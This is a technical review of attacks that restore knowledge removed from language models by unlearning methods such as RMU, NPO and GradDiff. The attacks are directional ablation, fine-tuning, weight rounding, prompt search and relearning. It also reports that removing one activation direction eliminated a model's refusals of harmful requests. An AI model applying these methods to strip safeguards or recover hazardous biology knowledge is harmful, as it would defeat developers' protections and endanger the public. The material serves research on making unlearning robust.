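Comparisons are easier when the checkpoint stays fixed and only the attack changes. One researcher tried to restore the biology knowledge of six published unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using directional ablation and, separately, fine-tuning on school maths. The original model scored 73.2%.

Directional ablation recovered 64% of the gap for NPO and 57% for RMU, but had no confirmed effect on GradDiff. RMU is a natural target for this kind of edit because it pushes activations towards one fixed vector. Fine-tuning on maths ranked the methods differently, recovering about 92% for RMU, 59% for GradDiff and 48% for NPO.

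The two lower figures for fine-tuning are hard to interpret. The maths training raised the GradDiff checkpoint's MMLU score from 24.9%, which is no better than guessing, to 54.7%. Its biology score may therefore have risen because the training repaired a broken model rather than reversed a change specific to biology. NPO's MMLU score stayed roughly flat, but the checkpoint wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its higher letter scores don't show that it could explain anything.

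RMU's 92% recovery is the most convincing of the three because its general ability didn't improve with the maths training. Training on maths problems restored almost all of the lost performance in the RMU model but only about half in the NPO model, which complicates Fan and colleagues' finding that RMU withstands unrelated fine-tuning better than NPO. Evidently, knowing which method was used isn't enough to predict how a particular checkpoint will respond.

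A small sample of written answers suggests that the letter scores overstate the recovery from ablation. When ablation changed RMU's answer, the model's written reasoning supported the new choice in only 40% of cases. However, the reasoning supported the answer only 63% of the time even on questions the model had answered correctly all along, so much of the incoherence was present before the ablation.

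The same experiments tested whether the models were just refusing to answer. In one RMU variant, removing a single direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but biology accuracy did not improve. Another checkpoint, trained to say it didn't know when asked about biology, refused none of the harmful requests, whereas the original Llama refused 98%. A model can lose its refusals without regaining its knowledge, and the reverse may also be possible.

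### Refusal and knowledge in TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent test, attacked 21 open models in nine ways. For most attacks, it tried 40 configurations on each model and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering general ability by more than 10%. Che and colleagues used a fixed list of settings for every model, so a better-tuned attack might have recovered more than their table shows.

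TamperBench's headline results concern refusal, measured with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a model complies with harmful requests in a specific and convincing way. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including versions of Llama that developers had hardened with RR, latent adversarial training or TAR to keep refusing. Hossain and colleagues state that they did not study defences that rely on a model lacking knowledge, so their results can't be added to the biology table as further evidence that unlearned facts return.

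TAR again did somewhat better than the others. It lowered the worst score after an attack from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for ordinary Llama. These results also concern refusal, but they suggest training against simulated attacks has some effect on more than one kind of safeguard.

The test measures general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and only these scores concern knowledge. The published TAR model scored 18% before any attack, while ordinary Llama scored about 45%. Part of the drop was due to formatting, because TAR didn't give a letter in 22% of its answers. But when Hossain and colleagues had another language model grade the content of the answers, TAR's score rose only to 24%, so its general knowledge, or its ability to use that knowledge, had also suffered. This result, from a different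 model and test, supports Che and colleagues' doubts about TAR.

WMDP is a minor part of TamperBench, one of several measures that Hossain and colleagues compared to see which change together. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, changes in general ability were only weakly related to changes in harmful compliance, so a rise in compliance is a poor indicator of how much a model knows.

How well a defence seemed to work also depended on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker fine-tuning attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the training data. Against it, tuning a version of TAR lowered Llama's harmfulness score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against full-strength fine-tuning, which could run for up to 1,024 steps, the score reached at least 0.82 however they tuned the defence.

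## Why can scrambled representations be partly restored by removing one direction?

Directional ablation restores much of the knowledge that RMU suppresses, because RMU teaches the model to add nearly the same pattern to its activations whenever it reads text from the forget set. Ablation removes that pattern and leaves most of the rest of the activations intact.

### What RMU trains the model to do

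RMU fine-tunes a model to make the sum of two terms as small as possible:

L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the vector of activations that the model in training produces for text x at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the vector that the original model produces there. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, and E means an average over the forget set or the retain set. The vector u has length 1 and points in a random direction, which the developer draws once and keeps fixed. c sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight of the second term.

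The first term pulls activations on forget text towards c·u, and the second penalises any change on retain text. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They trained only layers 5, 6 and 7 of the model's 32 for 500 steps, and measured the activations at layer 7.

They also moved the target to other layers and found that RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at later ones. In the early layers, activations on forget text were initially shorter than 6.5, and training stretched them to about that length. In later layers they were already longer than the target, and training hardly changed them. RMU therefore depends on adding something large relative to the activations already in the stream. A larger c further lowered accuracy on hazardous questions but also did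 more damage to general knowledge.

### What the trained model does

Łucki and colleagues chatted with the RMU version of Zephyr-7B and found it fully capable on harmless subjects until certain keywords came up. When they asked how to protect themselves from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" and soon produced only numbers and disconnected words. They suggest that the output keeps getting worse because each mildly suspicious word the model writes adds more noise for the next one.

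They then compared the activations for different words in a single prompt using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Before the first trigger word, the activations at layer 7 differed clearly from one another. From that word on, nearly all the similarities between them were above 0.8. This jump did not occur in the original model.

The later layers, which RMU doesn't change, now receive almost the same vector for every word, so they have little information for predicting the next word. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer processes it, so one oversized vector shrinks everything else in proportion. Dang, Pham and colleagues found that the RMU model was less confident about the words it generated, which fits this account.

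*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker trains into a model. Words from the forget set become triggers for the target vector, and even one of them in a harmless question can spoil the answer. The paper concludes that this kind of unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it.

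The target vector has to stay the same throughout training for the method to work. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested this with a close variant of RMU, whose target is the original activation plus c·u. With one fixed random vector, average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new vector at every step, accuracy fell only to 53.1%, because the conflicting updates largely cancelled out. With the changing vectors, activations on forget text ended up with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original ones, compared with 0.11 for the fixed vector. The constant target also gives an attacker a single direction to look for.

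### Adding a vector and taking it away

The arithmetic is easy to follow with three numbers in place of thousands. Suppose that the original model's activation for a question about capital cities is

a = (3, −1, 2)

and that the fixed direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Unlearning adds 10u:

a + 10u = (3, −1, 2) + (6, 8, 0) = (9, 7, 2)

The new vector is three times as long as the old one and points almost exactly along u, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. To remove the direction, an attacker calculates how much of the vector lies along u and subtracts that amount:

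(9, 7, 2) · u = 5.4 + 5.6 = 11

(9, 7, 2) − 11u = (2.4, −1.8, 2)

The result has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original activation. Ablation removes everything along u, which includes both the added 10 and a small part of the original activation (3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1). The rest of the original activation, which is at right angles to u, is recovered exactly.

In a real model the loss from this is usually tiny. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues show that if u is equally likely to point any way in a space of d dimensions, the chance that its cosine similarity to a given meaningful direction exceeds ε, in either sense, is at most

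2 · exp(−(d − 1)ε² / 2)

Zephyr's vectors have 4,096 entries, so the chance of a similarity above 0.06 is about 0.1%. This figure is only a guide, because RMU draws the entries of u between 0 and 1, which makes its directions less evenly spread. Still, removing u should remove little that the model needs.

The example assumes that unlearning adds to the original activation without removing it, but RMU's loss trains the model to replace it. If training reached its target exactly, the activation would be 10u = (6, 8, 0) for every forget text, and removing u would leave (0, 0, 0), so ablation would restore nothing. To reach that target, layers 5 to 7 would have to cancel everything that earlier layers had written to the stream. Ablation restores so much in practice that this cancellation must be far from complete.

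### Removing the direction from a real model

In 2024, two researchers tried this on Zephyr-7B and its published RMU version. They ran both models on hazardous prompts, averaged the activations at the last word of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other. Averaging helps because the differences between individual prompts appear in both averages and mostly cancel, while the vector that RMU adds does not:

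mean(a + c·u) − mean(a) = c·u

They did this separately for biology and cybersecurity, then kept the RMU model from writing to either direction. The writing can be blocked while the model runs, or permanently by editing the weights that write to the stream.

The gibberish mostly stopped, and the model's activations returned to nearly their original size and direction. The model regained about 71% of its lost accuracy on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity ones. But its fluent answers didn't always match the original model's. On one question, the original model named a specific example, while the repaired model replied that no example was known.

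The two researchers concluded that ablation undoes only a shallow part of RMU. They suggested that the deeper part comes from repurposed neurons. A neuron in a transformer responds to one pattern in the stream and writes another pattern back. By their reading of RMU's code, training changes only what the neurons write, not what they respond to. A neuron that used to add something useful on biology text may now add the noise vector instead.

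In the example with three numbers, suppose that one neuron had contributed (0, 0, 1) to the original activation and now writes 10u instead. The scrambled vector becomes (9, 7, 1), and removing u gives (2.4, −1.8, 1). This removes the noise, but half of the third entry is still missing, and further subtraction cannot restore it. The researchers' preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

### A separate direction for each layer

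Łucki and colleagues recovered more by computing a separate direction at each layer. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for the same RMU model. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

| What the attacker removes | Needs the original model? | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 29.9% | – |
| The same direction at every layer | Yes | 54.2% | 70% |
| One direction, at layer 7 only | Yes | 56.7% | 78% |
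| A separate direction at each layer | Yes | 64.7% | 101% |
| A separate direction at each layer, found by comparison with Wikipedia text | No | 52.5% | 66% |
| A separate direction at each layer, found by comparison with MMLU questions | No | 54.6% | 72% |

Removing a separate direction at each layer closed the whole gap and left the model's MMLU score at about 57%. On the cybersecurity questions, the same edit raised accuracy from 27.7% to 41.6%, closing 93% of the gap. Repurposed neurons can therefore account for much less of the lost accuracy, because subtracting vectors could not have restored what the model needed for these questions if RMU had destroyed a large part of it.

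The extra recovery probably comes from the other two layers that RMU trains. Removing directions at only layers 5, 6 and 7 restored all the lost accuracy, but removing one at layer 7 alone did not. The disturbance seems to begin before the layer where the loss measures it, and to point in a slightly different direction at each layer.

These are letter scores, so full recovery doesn't rule out some lasting damage to longer answers.

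Researchers have since tested other methods with the procedure. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it as one of three attacks on models trained to stop producing toxic text.

### Finding the direction without the original model

The best results all require the original model, which an outsider may not have. For the last two rows of the table, Łucki and colleagues used only the unlearned model and compared its average activations on forget text with those on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. They still recovered about two thirds to three quarters of the gap, but MMLU dropped from 57.1% to between 52% and 54%. This is probably because the difference between the averages contains whatever marks a text as biology as well as RMU's noise, so the edit removes some of the model's representation of biology too.

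To find the direction this way, Łucki and colleagues had to discard outliers, because Zephyr's activations for a few tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, are unusual enough to distort the averages. In another variant, they removed the direction along which the collected activations varied most. This variant reached 53.7% when they formatted the questions as a chat, but only 34.1% when they didn't.

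For comparison, the researchers ran the same ablation on a model unlearned with NPO and on one they had trained to refuse hazardous questions. With the help of the original model, ablation recovered 45% of the gap for NPO and 62% for the refusing model, but it lowered both models' MMLU scores. No single layer mattered much in these two models, since removing a direction at one layer raised accuracy to 38% at most. RMU's change is more concentrated, so it is easier to remove.

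That ranking doesn't always hold, since ablation recovered slightly more for NPO than for RMU on the published Llama-3-8B checkpoints. A fixed target makes the direction easy to find, but a method without a fixed target can still shift activations in a common direction.

### LUNAR and a change of rank one

LUNAR, a more recent method, avoids RMU's gibberish by steering activations on forget text into a region where the model responds that it doesn't know the answer. It retrains only one weight matrix in one layer. In 2026, a researcher used LUNAR to make Llama-2-7B forget a set of invented legal contracts, and then tried to reverse the change.

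Subtracting the old weight matrix from the new one showed how narrow the edit was. The difference was nearly of rank one, which means that it has approximately the form

W_new − W_old ≈ s · r · wᵀ

where s is a number, w picks out the inputs that trigger the change, and r is the pattern that the change adds to the output. Whatever the text, the edit can only add more or less of r. The model had answered about 5% of the questions on the forgotten contracts at the first attempt. With r removed, it answered all of them. That isn't very surprising, since removing r comes close to undoing the edit itself, and calculating it this way requires the original weights.

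The second attempt did not use the original weights or any knowledge of which layer LUNAR had changed. At each of the 32 layers, the researcher compared the model's average activations on prompts it refused with those on prompts it answered. The difference was far larger at layer 22, which LUNAR had edited, than at any other layer. The direction found there had a cosine similarity of 0.988 to the one calculated from the weights. Removing it at half strength raised first-attempt accuracy to 45%. Much weaker or stronger settings produced wrong answers or garbled text.

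So an outsider can locate a very concentrated edit from the model's behaviour alone, although recovering the answers took some tuning and worked for less than half of them. The contracts were synthetic, and the edit covered only one layer. Knowledge that was learned in ordinary pretraining, or removed by an edit spread over several layers, may be harder to recover this way.

The same researcher also trained the model by rewarding answers that overlapped with the correct ones. First-attempt accuracy rose from 5% to 60% after five passes, mainly through changes to layers before the edited one. The training therefore bypassed LUNAR's edit and left it mostly in place. Even before this training, the model gave a correct answer at least once in 16 tries for about 30% of the questions, so some of the knowledge was still accessible. It is harder to tell how much of the remaining improvement was recovery,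 because the rewards carry information about the answers.

### Why prompt searches fail where subtraction works

RMU resists Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known attack, much better than it resists ablation. GCG searches for a string of text that makes a model give a chosen answer when added to a prompt. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make that answer more likely, then tries the most promising ones.

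Li and colleagues ran this search against CUT, a forerunner of RMU that also pushes activations along chosen vectors. They tested a larger model, Yi-34B, on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search made the original model answer in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a powerful graphics card. Li and colleagues regarded this as a sign that the unlearning was resilient, though two questions are a small sample.

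In their 2024 paper, Dang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this kind of failure. Write the activation on forget text as c·u + ε, where ε is a small remainder that still depends on the prompt. Let g stand for the later layers and J for the loss that the attacker wants to reduce. The search needs to know how

J(g(c·u + ε))

changes when one token changes. The developer fixed c and u before training, so the tokens can affect the loss only through ε. If ε is small, the gradient is close to zero for every token, and the search has almost no information about which replacement to try.

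Ablation doesn't use that gradient. It needs a vector that stays the same across prompts, and RMU provides one. Because the vector is constant, it gives the search no guidance, but it also stands out clearly in an average over prompts. Once the vector is removed, the later layers receive only ε, which evidently still contains most of what they need.

This also explains how Łucki and colleagues found their 100-token string when the ordinary search had failed. They searched for a string that brought the unlearned model's activations close to those of the original, rather than one that produced a particular answer. This objective gives a useful signal inside the layers that RMU changed. They also put the string before the question so that it could act before any trigger word appeared.

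Łucki and colleagues used the layer-7 direction to find which words in a question triggered the noise, then slightly altered the spelling of those words. On the altered questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model. They warn that a failed prompt search can make noise-based unlearning look safer than it is.

### Methods without a single target

Representation rerouting (RR) and RepNoise also scramble activations on forget text, but neither sets a single target vector for all of them. RR only trains each new activation to be at right angles to the original one. For the activation (3, −1, 2), both (1, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 1) meet this requirement. With thousands of dimensions, there are many more options, and activations for different texts can point in different directions. Averaging over many texts may therefore not reveal a useful direction to subtract. But training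 could still settle on one shared direction, in which case ablation could work as it does on RMU.

RepNoise goes further. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, train the model with a loss of three parts:

L = L_stability + α · L_noise − β · L_ascent

L_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. L_ascent is the ordinary loss on harmful text, and the minus sign makes training increase it, as in gradient ascent. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise centred on zero, and training applies it layer by layer. If the activations were random noise unrelated to the text, they would carry no information about it, so subtracting a direction could not restore any.

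The RepNoise experiments tested whether the method could make Llama-2-7B-chat resist being fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. A classifier scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). After training on 10,000 examples at the highest of three learning rates, the undefended model scored 0.73 and the RepNoise model 0.12. A version trained without the noise term scored 0.77, so the noise contributed to the resistance.

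The depth of the changed layers also mattered. When Rosati and colleagues kept the first ten or so layers unchanged during the defence, the model lost its resistance and scored 0.72 or 0.73 after each attack. Keeping the last twelve unchanged made almost no difference. RMU changes only three layers, so an attacker has more to reuse.

Higher learning rates and more data could still defeat RepNoise, as could a different set of harmful questions. The test measured the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge, and Rosati and colleagues left attacks on activations to future work.

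In Che and colleagues' comparison on hazardous biology, fine-tuning recovered a larger share of the gap for RR and RepNoise, which have no fixed target vector, than for RMU. RMU's fixed vector makes it unusually easy to reverse by subtraction, but the vector can't be the main reason fine-tuning works, since fine-tuning reverses methods without one at least as well.

Xiao and colleagues offer a different explanation for fine-tuning. The push that RMU applies to an activation h is proportional to h − c·u. Since h itself lies largely along the dominant components, the directions in which activations vary most, so does much of the push. Their analysis implies that further training easily reverses changes along these directions. Their variant, RMU-MCU, first strips the dominant components from h and applies the loss to what is left:

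L_forget = E_forget ‖P(h) − c·u‖²

where P keeps only the minor components, the many directions in which activations vary little. This addresses relearning, but the target is still one fixed vector, so a difference in averages could in principle still reveal it.

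## Why does gradient ascent give way after a few training steps?

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of an answer, but the model can still retain the knowledge behind it. Ordinary training makes the largest updates when the correct answer has a low probability, so a suppressed answer can return faster than it disappeared.

### A push that grows as forgetting succeeds

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

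p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_j is the score of token j and p_j is its probability. If the correct token is y, the ordinary training loss is −log p_y. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each score, is

−(1 − p_y) for the correct token, and p_j for every other token j.

Training moves the scores against the gradient, so it raises the correct token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p_y, which shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1.

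Gradient ascent reverses the signs of the gradient descent update. It lowers the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is that token's probability, and raises the other tokens' scores. The push on the correct token's score grows from 0.01 when its probability is 99% to 0.99 when its probability is 1%, and it stays close to 1 however much further the score falls.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this failure catastrophic collapse. They attribute it to the gradient ascent loss, which has no lower limit. Every step can move the model's outputs by a constant amount, so the model can drift from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps. In their tests on TOFU's invented authors, the model briefly became more like one retrained without the forget set, then less like it. Its usefulness on other tasks fell to zero and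 it wrote gibberish.

The damage spreads because the same weights produce the scores for all text. The forget set also contains many ordinary words, which the model needs for everything else it writes. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss penalises words such as "did" and "get" along with the names and facts that the developer wants to remove.

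### How GradDiff and NPO limit the damage

GradDiff adds the ordinary loss on the retain set:

L = E_forget[log p(y|x)] − λ · E_retain[log p(y|x)]

where p(y|x) is the probability of the text y after the prompt x, and λ sets the weight of the second term. If lowering the probability of forget text also makes retain text less likely, the second term grows and pushes back. But it protects only what the retain set covers, and the first term still never fades, so a GradDiff model can still lose its fluency, as Che and colleagues' did.

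NPO changes the forget loss itself:

L = (2/β) · E_forget[log(1 + r^β)], with r = p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the same text, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. The gradient of this loss is the gradient from plain ascent multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is also 1 and NPO behaves just like gradient ascent. As the text becomes less likely, w shrinks. With β = 0.1, a passage whose probability has fallen by a factor of 10²⁰ gets a weight of about 0.02. In a passage of 100 tokens, this happens when the probability of each token falls by an average factor of only about 1.6.

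Zhang, Lin and colleagues show that this fading weight makes NPO approach collapse exponentially more slowly than plain gradient ascent. The drift grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps instead of the number itself. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent and loses this advantage. With a retain loss added, NPO could forget half of the TOFU data with reasonable results, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

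Developers also use very small learning rates. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists peak rates of 0.00001 or less in three popular unlearning benchmarks. Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003, at least 30 times higher. The retain loss, the fading weight and the small learning rates all protect the rest of the model by keeping it close to its original state, but they also leave much of the original model for an attacker to recover.

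### Pushing a score down and up again

Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia and has only three possible answers, with scores of 5 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne. The table shows what happens if each training step moves the scores by exactly the amounts in the formulas above.

| Stage | Canberra's score | Canberra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5.0 | 94% |
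| After 5 steps of gradient ascent | 4.6 | 88% |
| After 10 steps | 3.7 | 63% |
| After 14 steps | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| After 1 step of ordinary training | 2.1 | 9% |
| After 2 steps | 3.0 | 36% |
| After 3 steps | 3.7 | 64% |

Gradient ascent takes 14 steps to suppress the answer, but an attacker using ordinary training needs only three to make it the most likely answer again. A training step changes the answer's score least when the model is confident in that answer, which is where ascent begins, and most when the answer has been suppressed, which is where the attacker begins. A fifteenth step of ascent would lower Canberra's score by almost another full point, although the model already hardly ever gives that answer.

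Real training changes scores by changing weights, and many different weight changes can lower a score. Suppose that Canberra's score of 5 is the sum of 5 from the layers that look up the capital and 0 from a later weight that can raise or lower the answer. Training could bring the total down to 1 by erasing most of the lookup or by setting the later weight to −4. Both changes produce the same probabilities, so the forget loss is equally low. If other answers also depend on the lookup, the retain loss is lower after the second change.

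The example shows that the loss allows suppression. Because the attacker trains on the answer itself, showing that suppression actually happens requires other evidence.

### Restoring knowledge by rounding

Some of that evidence comes from quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Like directional ablation, quantization involves no training, so any unlearned text that a model outputs afterwards must still have been in its weights.

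Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on MUSE, a benchmark for making models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Across the methods with some form of retain loss, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding their weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. The table gives the results for the books. Recall measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

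| Model | Recall before rounding | Recall at 8 bits | Recall at 4 bits | Retained knowledge before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 |

Plain gradient ascent resisted rounding only because it had destroyed the model. NPO without a retain loss also lost all its retained knowledge, so its fading weight did not protect the model enough here. NPO with a retain loss preserved the most retained knowledge, but it also regained the most forgotten knowledge after rounding. The retrained model recalled no more after rounding than before, as expected, since it was never trained on the books.

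Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the size of the rounding steps. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the allowed values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. A weight that unlearning moved from 30 to 33 rounds to 25 at 4 bits, as it would have without unlearning. At 8 bits, 30 and 33 round to different values. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) adopts the same explanation and proposes training a small set of added weights, known as low-rank adapters, instead of making tiny changes to all the existing ones.

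However, small changes do not always vanish in this way. Suppose 1,000 weights are spread evenly between the allowed values and each moves by 3. About 12% cross a boundary and jump by 25, so the average change after rounding is still 3. Something else must stop the small changes from surviving.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, found a cause in the training software. The code that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used stores weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 and rounds them to the nearest available value after every step. Near 0.01, the available values are about 0.00006 apart. A typical unlearning step of 0.00001 is less than half that distance, so rounding returns the weight to its previous value, and the same thing happens at the next step. Near 0.001, the values are eight times closer together, so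 a step of that size does change the weight.

Unlearning left 83% of the weights unchanged. The changes were concentrated in weights close to zero, which some kinds of 4-bit rounding turn into zero or nearly zero regardless of how unlearning changed them.

To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the software rounds. They used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average is correct. After ten passes of NPO with a retain loss on the news articles, recall of the forgotten text was zero in both models. Rounding to one common 4-bit format then raised recall to 30.2 in the model trained with ordinary rounding and to 0.09 in the one trained with stochastic rounding. Unlearning had removed far more than necessary from the stochastic-rounding model, so they also compared copies from earlier in training. Rounding those copies to 4 bits raised recall from 9.1 to 34.0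 in the one trained with ordinary rounding, but only from 10.8 to 12.8 in the one trained with stochastic rounding.

A software change prevents most of the recovery, so quantization is weaker evidence against the gradient ascent and NPO losses themselves. The results still support the idea that small weight changes are fragile. In a single run with ordinary rounding, a learning rate ten times higher also removed the recovery, because the steps were large enough not to be rounded away.

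Larger changes can damage knowledge the model is meant to keep. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and restricted training to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. For NPO with a retain loss, this kept recall of the books at zero after rounding, but knowledge of the retained material fell from 57.0 to 46.1 before any rounding. With GradDiff, the model's score on a separate factual test fell from 6.7 to 0. Stochastic rounding can also cause too much forgetting unless the developer adjusts the learning rate or stops training earlier.

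The effect also depends on the forget set and the rounding format. Fan, Wang and colleagues' comparison found no recovery on hazardous biology at 4 bits, and Yuan and Yuan found none on the cybersecurity questions. One possible reason, based on their audit, is that the WMDP code they ran changed at least 78% of the weights it trained. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by shifting a model's internal representations, reports that its forgetting largely survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits.

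### Losing track of the key words

Zhang, Qian and colleagues looked for suppression in how a model reads its prompt. They deleted one token of a question at a time and measured how much less likely the model's answer became:

C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without x_i, y)

where LP is the average log probability of the tokens in the answer y. The tokens with the largest positive values are the key tokens, on which the answer depends most. For a question about the pay rise that nurses in Scotland accepted in 2023, they include "rise" and "Scotland".

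The study compared the key tokens before and after unlearning for six methods, including GradDiff, RMU and two versions of NPO. On questions about news articles, the key tokens stayed similar in about 70% of cases where the models still answered correctly and 35% of cases where they now answered incorrectly. The difference was much smaller on WMDP, where the figures were 24% and 18%.

This alone doesn't show that lost focus causes forgetting, because the researchers computed the key tokens for whatever answer the model gave, and a different answer would probably depend on somewhat different words anyway.

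In their second, more informative experiment, they left the unlearned weights unchanged and added a short instruction to the prompt, such as "Your answer should focus on", followed by some of the original key tokens. This recovered an average of 51% of the forgotten answers about the news, 31% about the Harry Potter books and 54% on WMDP. Sampling several answers to the original question recovered 34%, 15% and 31%, respectively.

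The WMDP figure is the least convincing, because the researchers tried several combinations of key tokens and each attempt gave the model another chance to guess the right one of four letters. Lucky guesses are much less likely on the news questions, which have no answer options. The instruction recovered 73% of the forgotten answers to those questions for NPO with an ordinary retain loss, 28% for GradDiff and under 10% for RMU. The NPO model evidently still had most of the answers but no longer gave them when asked in the usual wording.

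An outsider couldn't use this method directly, because finding the original key tokens requires a model that still answers correctly. But as a diagnosis it fits the Canberra example, in which the lookup still works and a small change in the input is enough to outweigh the suppression.

### Would a flatter loss hold better?

The fragility may also come from how sharply the loss changes with the weights around the unlearned model. If the loss is steep there, a small change to the weights can restore what the model forgot, whereas the same change would have little effect if the loss were flat.

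Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for flat ground. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to the forget loss:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is a change that an attacker might make to them, and ρ limits the size of that change. The training program approximates the worst such change at every step:

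1. It computes the gradient of the forget loss at the current weights.
2. It moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that undoes the forgetting fastest.
3. It computes the forget gradient at this new location.
4. It returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient and the ordinary retain gradient.

For small ρ, this is roughly the same as minimising L_forget + ρ‖∇L_forget‖, which adds a penalty for steepness. The link to relearning assumes that the attacker's loss is the forget loss with its sign reversed. This is exactly true for gradient ascent but only approximately true for NPO, because the fading weight flattens NPO's loss, while the gradient of the attacker's ordinary loss is not scaled down.

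Fan, Jia and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, then retrained the resulting models on a few texts from the forget set. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scores about 64%.

| Method | No attack | 20 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
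| GradDiff | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff with SAM | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Without SAM, 60 texts or three passes over 20 texts restored almost all the lost accuracy for every method. With SAM, three passes over 20 texts restored about 39% of the lost accuracy for NPO, and one pass over 60 texts restored about 76%, so SAM delayed the recovery more than it prevented it.

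SAM helped RMU least. Fan, Jia and colleagues suggest this is because RMU changes only three layers, while an attacker can change all of them. Spreading SAM's simulated changes over the first seven layers made RMU somewhat more robust than limiting them to the three layers RMU trains.

NPO with SAM also held up better than plain NPO after training on 60 examples of unrelated text (news articles, school maths problems or film reviews). SAM therefore also helps against attackers who have none of the forget set.

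On MUSE, the improvement was much smaller. After relearning on news articles, exact recall was 56.6 for the plain NPO model and 51.5 for the SAM version, compared with 58.3 for the original model. For the Harry Potter books, the scores were 67.5 for plain NPO and 58.4 with SAM. The result also depended on ρ. At a tenth of the chosen value, the SAM model recalled slightly more of the books after the attack than plain NPO did. At ten times the chosen value, it recalled less, but its knowledge of the retained material fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

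Other researchers have had less success with SAM. Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested it with RTT and found that it sometimes made the rise in accuracy slightly smaller, but often reduced general ability. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, ran NPO with SAM on the Harry Potter books and found that the model's knowledge of the retained material dropped almost to zero as unlearning continued. Fan, Jia and colleagues had reported that adding SAM caused almost no loss by the point where they stopped, so the outcome may depend heavily on how long unlearning runs.

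The strength of the attack may explain part of the disagreement. SAM flattens the loss only within a distance ρ of the unlearned weights. A few updates on 20 texts may keep the weights within or near that region, but RTT retrains on most of the forgotten facts and can move them well beyond it.

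## Why does retraining on some facts bring back others?

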